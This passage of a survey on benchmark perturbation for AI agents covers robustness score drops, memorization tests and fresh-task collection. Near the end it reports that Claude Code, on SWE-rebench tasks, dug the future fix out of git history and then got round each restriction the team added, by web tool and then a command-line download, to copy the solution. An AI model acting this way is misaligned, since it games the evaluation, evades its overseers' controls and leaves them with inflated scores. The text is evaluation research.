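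| Translation or interception | Anything that passes between agent and environment | One per seed or pattern of faults | The real environment doesn't change | Gaps in the translation, faults that never reach the agent or never end | One program per interface, slightly slower runs |
| Configuration files | Look, language and data of purpose-built apps | Product of the options | The grader reads the app's state, not its appearance | Unsolvable data, unrealistic apps | Building the apps |
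| Language-model rewriting | Any text or code | One per call to the model | Only the checks that follow | Lost, added or false facts | Model calls and review for every variant |

The last column leaves out the cost of running the agents, which can be far higher. One pass of DeepSeek-v4-Flash over Chen and colleagues' 500 transformed repositories used about 1.85 billion input tokens, 3.5 times as many as on the originals.

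### Filling in templates

A template is a request with blanks, called slots. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, about 3.4 per template. People chose the slot values, which limits how many tasks a team can make.

A program can produce far more by filling the slots in a template. An invented example for a shop is `List the {number} best-selling {category} products in {month}`. With numbers from 1 to 5, 20 categories and 12 months of data, this template gives 5 × 20 × 12 = 1,200 requests. Three slots with ten values each would give 1,000, and a fourth such slot would raise that to 10,000.

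Some combinations have no answer. If five of the categories sold nothing in four of the months, the program has to exclude 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 requests, which leaves 1,100. It also has to look up the correct answer to each remaining request in the shop's database.

The 1,100 requests are also far from independent. An agent that can list the five best-selling lamps in March can also list the top three, and can probably do the same for April. If an agent always passed or failed all the tasks from a template together, WebArena would amount to 241 independent tests, and a pass rate of 40% would have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 1.7 points for 812 independent tasks. Filling each slot with more values therefore adds less precision than the number of tasks suggests, and only new templates test new skills.

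### Guarantees and reach of the other methods

Rule-based rewriting can also produce many versions of one file. Mahmud and colleagues rewrite 70% of the places where a transformation fits, so a file with ten such places gives 120 versions, the number of ways to choose seven places out of ten. But their rules are safe because they limit what gets changed. The rule that renames local variables leaves out function parameters, loop variables, imported names, and any variable that gets its value from a function call, so most of the names a programmer would recognize stay the same.

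A translator can rename almost everything because the real code never changes, but it may mishandle a command and make the agent fail. Kara and colleagues checked their interception program for this kind of side effect by running it without injecting any faults. Pass rates stayed about the same as without the program, and tasks took roughly 10% longer. To check a translator, researchers could rename the files in copies of a few repositories, then run the same agents on those copies and through the translator. If the agents did better on the renamed copies, some of the drop that Chen and colleagues measured would come from the translator.

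Interception can also add content to a page. Kara and colleagues used it to show a pop-up that offered free bitcoin and led to an unrelated website. GPT-4o clicked the pop-up's button in 109 of the 112 REAL tasks. This tests resistance to deception rather than recovery from faults, although the same program produces both kinds of perturbation.

Configuration files can produce many variants, but the published experiments use few of them. OpenApps has eight ready-made versions, which would give 8⁶ = 262,144 combinations if the version could be set separately for each of its six apps. In their main experiment, however, Ullrich and colleagues switched all six apps together.

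Language-model rewriting works on the widest range of tasks but gives the weakest guarantee that the variant is correct, because a model, unlike a rule, can accidentally drop a number. Running the original tests catches many such errors in rewritten code, but office tasks that only a language model can grade have no tests to run.

### One method, many drops

The same method can produce very different drops. In AgentRobustBench, Zhou and colleagues applied three of the methods to a common pool of 199 tasks, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points when a language model reworded the tasks. When Xu and colleagues had a language model remove or falsify information, scores on APEX-Agents fell by 15.3 points. Error messages injected by the harness lowered o4-mini's score by 4 to 64 points, depending on the message's content.

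Chen and colleagues found that on the code questions of SWE-QA, GPT-5.4-mini lost 3.95 points with the translator, 1.05 with rule-based reordering, 0.85 with rewriting by a language model and 0.03 with rewording. These drops don't reliably rank the methods, because the translator was also the only one of the four to change names throughout the repository. Its larger drop may be due to the renaming as much as to the translation.

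No independent study seems to have run several published generators on the same benchmark with the same agents. The closest may be *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (2025), in which Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor reworded the requests and modified the tool lists in BFCL tasks. According to Zhou and colleagues, accuracy fell by 13–19%, and many of the errors were wrong parameter values. If grading requires an exact match, some of those values could be acceptable answers marked as wrong, such as a city's name written in another form.

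A rough substitute is to compare separate studies that used mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench tasks. MiniMax M2.5 lost 2.7 points when Mahmud and colleagues rewrote the code at random and 9.5 points when Tan and colleagues had a simulated user insert faulty edits. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 8.0 points on Kim and colleagues' casual requests and 11.0 points on Tan and colleagues' faulty edits. However, these studies used different sets of tasks (28 versus 200 tasks for MiniMax M2.5).

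### The drops in one table

The table orders the results by relative drop. Where it lists several models, the scores are averages. "Mostly" means the researchers meant to keep all the information but lost some clues or details, and "delayed" means a fault blocked the information at first. StressWeb scores the share of milestones reached, and APEX-Agents gives partial credit.

| Benchmark | Change | Models (released) | Canonical | Perturbed | Point drop | Relative drop | Tasks | Information kept? |
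| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenApps | Dark theme | GPT-4o (2024) | 78 | 81 | −3 | −4% | 15 | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified | Random code rewriting, mini-SWE-agent | 4 (2025–26) | 89.1 | 87.7 | 1.3 | 2% | 28 | Mostly |
| AgentRobustBench | Typos and new wording | 21 (2024–26) | 66.3 | 63.6 | 2.7 | 4% | 199 | Mostly |
| SWE-bench Pro | Random code rewriting, OpenCode | 4 (2025–26) | 79.3 | 75.7 | 3.7 | 5% | 26 | Mostly |
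| WebArena | Shuffled labels in the page code, SCAFFOLD agent | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 42.7 | 40.6 | 2.1 | 5% | 812 | Yes |
| τ-bench, airline | Reworded requests | 13 (2024 onwards) | 62.0 | about 56 | about 6 | 9% | 26 | Mostly |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faulty edits by a simulated user | 9 (2025–26) | 74.2 | 66.5 | 7.7 | 10% | 200 | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | New names | 3 (2025–26) | 54.7 | 48.1 | 6.6 | 12% | 500 | Mostly |
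| SWE-bench Verified and Pro | Short, casual requests | DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 53.9 | 45.9 | 8.0 | 15% | 381 | No |
| APEX-Agents | Missing, redundant or false text | 10 (2026) | 70.3 | 55.0 | 15.3 | 22% | 25 | Partly |
| Toolathlon | Missing, redundant or false text | 10 (2026) | 25.0 | 18.4 | 6.6 | 26% | 25 | Partly |
| τ²-bench | Bad tool results | 25 configurations (mostly 2025) | 64 | 42 | 22 | 34% | A quarter of the set | No |
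| BreakingWeb | Faults, decoys, false confirmations | 6 (2025–26) | 55.8 | 32.9 | 22.9 | 41% | 519 | No |
| AgentRobustBench | Error after the first call | 21 (2024–26) | 66.3 | 37.0 | 29.3 | 44% | 199 | Delayed |
| StressWeb | Buttons that need a double click | 8 (2025) | 53.9 | 26.2 | 27.7 | 51% | 149 | No |
| AgentRobustBench | Rival tool with another price or speed | 21 (2024–26) | 66.3 | 25.5 | 40.8 | 62% | 102–144 per type | Partly |
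| WebArena | Network errors | GPT-4o (2024) | 12.4 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 70% | 660 | Delayed |
| OpenApps | Dark theme | UI-TARS-1.5-7B (2025) | 41 | 5 | 36 | 88% | 15 | Yes |
| OpenApps | Best against worst of eight versions | Kimi-VL (2025) | 63 | 4 | 59 | 94% | Up to 15 | Partly |
| WebVoyager | Network errors | GPT-4o (2024) | 42 | 2 | 40 | 95% | 643 | Delayed |

### Why the drops differ so much

The score drops differ most clearly by whether the agents lost information. Eight of the 20 rows kept all or most of the information, and in seven of them the relative drop was 12% or less. The exception is UI-TARS with the dark theme, which failed at one screen resolution but not at another. In the other 12 rows, the agents lost something they needed, got false information, or first had to get past a fault. Those drops ranged from 10% to 95%, and ten were above 20%.

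The effect of a model's strength is harder to pin down. In AgentPerturb, the three models with the highest scores on a general index of ability (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-K3) lost less than half as large a share of their scores as the other seven on average. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 were the least affected by faulty user edits. In AgentRobustBench, however, the larger model in a family often lost more:

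| Model | Test | Original accuracy | Point drop | Accuracy after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Error after the first call | 67.3% | 29.3 | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Error after the first call | 75.4% | 37.7 | 37.7% |
| LoopTool-8B | Rival tool | 71.4% | 42.9 | 28.5% |
| LoopTool-32B | Rival tool | 77.9% | 50.9 | 27.0% |

The 32-billion-parameter models outscored the small ones on the original tasks but only matched them on the altered tasks, so their score drops look bigger.

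How a model is trained may matter more than its size. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned tool use by imitating correct calls fell from 59.8% to 2.1% when the first call returned an error, a relative drop of 96%. ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B, trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, fell from 63.8% to 32.3%, a relative drop of 49%. The two models scored similarly on the original tasks, so those scores would not have predicted the difference. Zhou and colleagues tested only one such pair.

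Newer models don't necessarily do better. Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much faster. Their reliability score also covers how consistent agents are and how well they predict their own failures, so it doesn't measure only robustness to changes.

Part of the range comes from how the drop is calculated. On OpenApps, Kimi-VL's relative drop is 94% from the version where it scored highest to the one where it scored lowest, excluding tasks it failed in every version. The drop is 90% from the default version to the worst, and 41% from the default to the average of the other seven.

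Low canonical scores also inflate relative drops. The models in AgentPerturb lost 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and 6.6 on Toolathlon, but the relative drop was larger on Toolathlon because their canonical score there was only 25%.

A low starting score makes the relative drop less certain as well. Let p and q be the canonical and perturbed pass rates, and n and m the number of runs behind each. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of the relative drop is approximately

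(q/p) × √((1 − p)/(np) + (1 − q)/(mq))

For GLM-5.2's 56% drop on Toolathlon (p = 0.16, q = 0.071, n = 25, m = 300), this gives a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. For the same 56% drop from a canonical pass rate of 80%, it would be about 6 points. Studies with low canonical scores therefore need more runs of the original tasks.

### Rankings, costs and concentration

Rankings of agents by robustness rarely carry over from one setting to another. Of four models tested on rewritten code, Qwen 3.6-27B had the smallest score drop in one harness and the largest in another. In AgentPerturb, Kimi-K3 was the most robust of ten models on APEX-Agents but sixth on Toolathlon. The rank correlation between the ten models' relative drops on the two benchmarks is about 0.05, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Noise would also push this number towards zero, so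 it's weak evidence that robustness depends on the benchmark. Either way, these results don't support choosing a model for one job because it held up well in a test of another.

Token use often rises even when scores change little. DeepSeek-v4-Flash kept 92% of its pass rate on the transformed repositories, but its input tokens per success (input tokens per task divided by the pass rate) rose from 1.4 million to 5.5 million.

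The number of tokens used per success can also mislead, because agents that give up early use few tokens. With network errors on WebArena, GPT-4o read 7,300 tokens per task, down from 40,100. Its pass rate fell proportionally less, so its tokens per success dropped from 320,000 to about 200,000. On WebVoyager, where it kept trying, its tokens per success rose from 200,000 to about 6.3 million. When the score falls, a drop in tokens per success suggests that the agent is giving up, while a rise suggests that it is searching for another way. These problems call for different remedies, so both the score and the tokens per success are worth reporting.

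A few tasks or settings often account for much of an average drop. Across the 224 combinations of task, model and harness on SWE-bench Verified, rewriting the code lowered the pass rate in 65, raised it in 35 and left it unchanged in 124. On SWE-bench Pro, it lowered the rate in 79 of 208 combinations and raised it in 44. The largest average drop, 6.7 points for Opus, came mostly from three of 26 tasks, which lost 40 points on average.

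This makes the average sensitive to the choice of tasks. Suppose that three in 26 of all similar tasks are this fragile. A random set of 26 would contain three on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. Each adds 40/26, or about 1.5 points, to the average drop, so the fragile tasks would typically contribute 2 to 7 points, depending only on which tasks the researchers picked. Repeating each task 20 times, as Mahmud and colleagues did, doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Researchers would need to test more tasks.

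## Whether variants reveal or reduce memorization

A score drop on a perturbed variant is evidence of memorization only if the same change lowers scores less on tasks the model can't have seen. The one published attempt at this comparison, by Chen and colleagues, is too small to settle the question. Questioning models directly has given better evidence that they know SWE-bench Verified, which is partly why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Making new variants for every test round stops models from memorizing them, but a model that knows the original bug fix can usually still apply it.

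### Task, background and format

Training can expose a model to a benchmark in three ways. One benchmark task, for example, is to fix a Django bug that allows usernames to end in a line break. A model has task exposure if its training data included this bug report or its fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z`. It has background exposure if the data included Django's source code and documentation, and format exposure if it was trained on many other tasks with an issue text, a repository and hidden tests.

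Only the first two can lead to memorization in the sense used here. Format exposure is more like practising on old exam papers, and it still raises scores above what the model would achieve on work that doesn't look like a benchmark. In reasoning that OpenAI published from another Django task, GPT-5.2 wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The prompt may have mentioned the tests, but the model could also have learned to expect them.

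The table shows what each change does to the three kinds of exposure.

| Change | Task | Background | Format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, casual request | Fix survives | Survives | Partly disturbed |
| New names throughout a repository | Fix survives, but not word for word | Names lost, structure survives | Survives |
| Reordered or rewritten code | Fix survives | Partly disturbed | Survives |
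| New data, such as prices | Recalled answer may be wrong | Partly disturbed | Survives |
| Edited policy rule | Recalled answer may be wrong | That rule is lost | Survives |
| New page layout | Recalled clicks fail | Partly disturbed | Survives |
| New task from a well-known repository | Removed | Survives | Survives |
| New task from a private repository | Removed | Removed | Survives |

Renaming a repository therefore mostly tests background exposure. It is a poor test of whether the model remembers the fix, which is what people usually mean by benchmark contamination.

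### From a drop to memorization

The argument that a score drop reveals memorization needs three premises:

1. The drop is real, and not the result of chance or faulty variants.
2. An agent that had never seen the benchmark would do equally well on both versions.
3. The agent lost something it remembered from the benchmark or its surroundings, and not some other advantage.

The first premise fails for many of the drops in the earlier sections because they are no larger than chance could produce. The second premise fails more often. StressWeb's double-click rule halved the average score on websites that were new to every model, so a large drop can occur without memorization.

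The third premise is the hardest to check. An agent may do worse on a renamed Django because it can no longer use what it knows about Django, because the new names are misleading, or because it is brittle. Even if the first cause is the right one, that doesn't prove the agent had seen the test.

Likewise, the lack of a score drop does not show that a model hasn't memorized the benchmark. It could show this only if the change made the memorized material useless, and a memorized fix still works after most of the changes in the table.

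### The same change on old and new tasks

Applying the same change to old tasks and to post-release tasks tests the second premise directly. Any extra difficulty should affect both sets, while memorized tasks can only help on the old ones. An invented example:

| Tasks | Canonical | Perturbed | Point drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 old tasks | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| 400 post-release tasks | 60% | 55% | 5 |

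The 5-point drop on the new tasks estimates how much the change lowers the score of an agent that has never seen the task. The score on the old tasks drops 12 points, and memorization might explain the extra 7.

The seven-point difference may still be due to chance because it combines four noisy scores. With one run per task and version, its standard deviation can be as high as √((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.58 × 0.42 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 400), or about 5 points. Five runs per task and version would reduce that limit to about 2 points.

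Unequal difficulty between old and new tasks is a worse problem. Suppose that nothing has been memorized and that the change makes any agent lose one success in six. If a model passes 72% of the old tasks and 18% of the harder new ones, its scores fall to 60% and 15%. The drops are 12 and 3 points, and the 9-point difference looks like memorization. Comparing relative drops avoids this error, since both are 17%.

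They don't solve it when the change affects some tasks more than others. In the next example, the change affects only medium-difficulty tasks, again without any memorization.

| Tasks | Canonical pass rate | Perturbed pass rate | Share of old set | Share of new set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 100% | 100% | 30% | 15% |
| Medium | 80% | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Hard | 0% | 0% | 10% | 75% |

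The old set's score falls from 78% to 66%, and the new set's from 23% to 21%. The old set's drop is larger in both points (12 against 2) and relative terms (15% against 9%), but only because the old set contains more medium tasks. SchrodingerRepo's control on post-release tasks could have this flaw.

One remedy is to compare tasks of the same difficulty, since the medium tasks lose 20 points in both sets. The difficulty ratings shouldn't come from the tested model's own successes, because that would bring back the selection problem from the CyberGym experiment. Automatic ratings aren't accurate enough yet. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on human ratings of SWE-bench tasks to predict whether a task takes more than an hour. It was right for 81% of 413 test cases, but always guessing "less than an hour" would have been right for 76%.

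Testing two models on the same tasks avoids the need for difficulty ratings. SWE-rebench keeps its old tasks, and Andriushchenko (2026) lists 860 of them by month. Suppose one model came out in summer 2025 and another in summer 2026. Tasks from autumn 2025 are new to the earlier model, but the later one may have trained on them. Tasks from autumn 2026 are new to both. If renaming lowers the earlier model's score equally on both sets but lowers the later model's score more on the 2025 tasks, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

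Even this design could miss memorization. If a model remembers the fix itself, renaming may lower its score less on old tasks than on new ones, which would shrink the extra drop or make it negative.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI said it made the decision because some tests reject correct solutions and because models had seen the tasks.

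At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 audited tasks, which o3 had not solved consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests require solutions to match details of the human fix. In 18.8%, the tests check things that the description doesn't mention. Another 5.1% have other faults. In one task, the original pull request fixed three bugs in `nthroot_mod`, a SymPy function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The tests check all three fixes, but the issue text describes only one of the bugs.

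Tasks like this can reveal memorization without any perturbation. An agent that passes the SymPy task has fixed two bugs that nobody told it about, which may mean that it was unusually thorough or that it already knew the pull request.

The audit found faults in 82 tasks. An agent that failed all 82 and solved every other task would score 83.6%. In September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, which is 15 failures in 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Some of the faulty tasks can surely be passed by luck or a good guess, since OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible, and o3 may have solved some of them occasionally. But guesswork is unlikely to account for 67 passes. Claude Opus 5 may have remembered solutions or found them during the run. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark.

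OpenAI got its direct evidence by having GPT-5 question other models. GPT-5 had the fix and the tests, so its questions could have revealed the answer. A second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the published examples.

The examples don't all show the same kind of exposure. When asked about a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But the human fix deleted those lines, so the model could have learned them from any older public copy of the library without seeing the task. Gemini 3 Flash's answer about the Django username bug is stronger evidence of task exposure because it included the exact line numbers of the change, which normally appear only in a record of the fix.

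OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it also found some contamination, but less often and in milder forms, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. OpenAI also called for benchmarks with tasks that people write privately.

### Fresh tasks from GitHub

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live avoid task exposure by collecting new tasks. For SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 mostly Python repositories. They kept the roughly 153,400 that resolved a single issue, changed between 1 and 15 files, and came with tests. A language model then wrote installation instructions for each project, which worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. As in SWE-bench, the human fix had to make failing tests pass. The final dataset has 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories.

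The leaderboard uses a small selection of recent tasks. The team runs every model five times in the same simple harness and marks any score that includes tasks older than the model. In the conference talk *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov (2026) says the team also checks the tasks by hand each month.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live with 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, based on GitHub issues opened since 2024. Under controlled conditions, agents scored substantially lower on it than on SWE-bench. But a model from 2025 could have trained on some issues from 2024, so only the newest tasks are certain to be unseen.

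In the February 2026 round of SWE-rebench, with 57 tasks from 46 repositories, Claude Opus 4.6 came first at 65.3%, just ahead of GPT-5.2 at 64.4% and GLM-5 at 62.8%. Those models have since had successors. For a comparison of old and new tasks in the same harness, the best published data are from 2025:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 | Point gap | Relative gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
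| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 | 18% |

Badertdinov and colleagues conclude that contamination may have inflated some of the Verified scores, but the new tasks may also be harder. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes Verified as a set of simple bug fixes in familiar repositories. Developers also screened the Verified tasks, while SWE-rebench (2025) relied mostly on automatic filters. Its creators acknowledge that some of its tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue text alone. Either difference would produce a score gap even for a model that had memorized nothing.

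Comparing the two DeepSeek versions is more informative than the gaps, because both were tested on the same tasks. The newer version scored 4.5 points higher than the older one on Verified but 0.6 points lower on the new tasks. Harder tasks alone don't easily explain why the improvement would vanish. DeepSeek may have trained the newer version on material closer to SWE-bench, or improved it mainly at simple fixes. The 5.1-point difference between the two changes has a standard deviation of about 2 points from repeated runs, and more if we include the uncertainty from the choice of new tasks (about 105, judging by the percentages).

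The dates of the tasks had little effect on their own. Four of the models in the 2025 study came out before March 2025, so the January and March–April tasks were both practically new to them. These models scored 1.9 points higher on average on the later tasks. The nine configurations of newer models, which might have seen the January tasks, scored 0.1 points lower on the later ones. The 2-point difference between the groups is in the direction contamination would produce, but it's small enough to be chance.

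An agent can also find the solution to a new task during the run. Badertdinov describes how Claude Code, working on SWE-rebench tasks, searched the repository's full commit history with `git log --all`, found the future fix and copied it. After the team removed the later history, the agent fetched the original discussion from GitHub with its web tool. When the team restricted that tool, the agent downloaded the same material with a command-line program. A task collected from a merged pull request always has its solution online, so using new tasks protects only against memorization.

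### What new seeds, private variants and new tasks remove

Benchmark creators can change the test for every evaluation round in several ways, and each leaves some advantage in place.

| New in each round | What it removes | What survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | Memory of earlier variants | Original fix, repository structure, practice with the generator |
| Private variants | Training on the variants, if they stay private | Original fix, repository structure |
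| Public tasks | Memory of the tasks | Knowledge of the repositories, solutions that agents can find online |
| Private tasks | Memory of the tasks, solutions online | Practice with the format, and often knowledge of the repositories |

A new seed can rename `UsernameValidator` every month, but its regular expression still ends in `$`, and the fix is still to replace `$` with `\Z`. A model that has memorized the fix only has to find that expression.

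To catch this, the variant has to change the correct fix as well. If the altered issue also required Django to forbid the plus sign in usernames, a model that recited the published fix would add `\Z`, still allow the plus sign, and fail. This variant needs new tests, so strictly speaking it is a new task, but it takes much less work than writing one from scratch. A failed run can also show whether the agent recited the old answer, as with the edited cancellation rule in the airline policy.

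Keeping variants private prevents developers from training on them in advance, as long as the generator stays private too. With fresh tasks, developers can still train on similar ones. Badertdinov says that frontier AI companies trained on the public SWE-rebench tasks. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) has since extended the collection method to other programming languages to supply more training tasks. A model trained on these has practised on the same kind of task, from the same source, as the next month's test.

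Training on thousands of real pull requests may make a model better at fixing bugs. It may also teach the model what the pipeline's filters let through, such as fixes that touch at most 15 files and always come with tests. A higher score could come from either, so the score alone doesn't show which the model has learned.

Private tasks protect best against memorization, but they are expensive. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects, and each request has its own solution and grader. Of these tasks, 24 are published and 76 are private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, with partial credit. The projects are public, so models may still have seen their code in training.

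The private startup code that Deng and colleagues used for part of SWE-Bench Pro also removes most of the background exposure. Comparing scores on a benchmark's public and private tasks can reveal leaks too, but works best when the two parts are equally difficult, for example because the creators split the tasks at random.

### Comparing one round with the next

Replacing the tasks makes scores from different rounds harder to compare. If the true pass rate is near 50%, scores on two independent rounds of 500 tasks differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 points. That standard deviation would be up to about 9 points for rounds of 57 tasks, the size of the February SWE-rebench round, and up to about 7 points for rounds of 110 tasks. Reducing it to 1 point would take 5,000 tasks per round.

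The standard errors on the SWE-rebench leaderboard, such as 0.66 points for Claude Opus 4.6, leave out this uncertainty because they only measure how much the score varies between runs on the same tasks.

The first two SWE-rebench rounds of 2026 show how far scores can move when the models stay the same. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026) lists the January scores, and AI-Radar gives the number of tasks in that round.

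| Model | January (48 tasks) | February (57 tasks) | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 60.0% | +12.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3% | 58.7% | +17.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |

SWE-rebench also changed its rules for February. It dropped the limit of 80 steps per task, removed worked examples from the prompt, and for some tasks told agents the names of the functions the tests call. Easier tasks, the new rules, or both could explain the higher scores. Rerunning the January tasks under the February rules would show how much each contributed.

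Benchmarks could instead run a few unchanged models in every round and subtract their average change from every model's score. But the estimate of how much easier February was would differ by about 8 points depending on which of these four models was used. GLM-5 went from 5.0 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 2.8 points ahead.

Scores vary less between rounds when each round uses new variants of the same tasks instead of new tasks. Suppose an agent passes half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If two rounds use equally hard variants of the same 500 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, compared with 3.2 for two independent sets of 500 tasks. The difference varies less because the mix of easy and hard tasks stays the same.

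Running the agents costs a moderate amount for a small round. The listed costs per problem for the 34 entries in the February round add up to $23.62. If these are costs per run, the whole round of 57 tasks with five runs each cost about $6,700, and a round of 500 tasks would cost about $59,000. People's time may matter more, because each new task needs checking and, in Badertdinov's experience, technical problems ruin one or two model runs every month.

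According to AI-Radar, SWE-rebench moved from small monthly rounds to larger batches in 2026. Larger batches make scores more precise but give developers more time to train on published tasks.

### Whether regeneration slows score inflation

No benchmark seems to publish newly generated variants of the same tasks on a schedule. SchrodingerRepo can create a new version for each run, but Chen and colleagues tested it only once, on four models. SWE-rebench updates on a schedule, but it replaces the tasks instead of varying them. There seems to be no published evidence that either approach slows the rise in scores caused by contamination.

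An experiment could measure how much score inflation regeneration removes by keeping one public set of variants unchanged and making a fresh private set from the same tasks for each round. Suppose a model released before the public set scores 60% on both, and a year later a new model scores 80% on the public variants and 72% on fresh ones. The 8-point gap would be that inflation, and the other 12 points of improvement would be real progress or memory of the original tasks. With 500 tasks and one run of each version, the gap would have a standard deviation of up to about 3 points, so it would be fairly clear evidence of inflation.

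Leaderboards could report a similar comparison now. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its checks for leaked tasks and a second score on any cleaned-up subset. For SWE-rebench, the second score could cover only tasks created after the model's release. It would still need to be adjusted for difficulty, because one month's tasks can be much easier than another's, as the January and February rounds showed.
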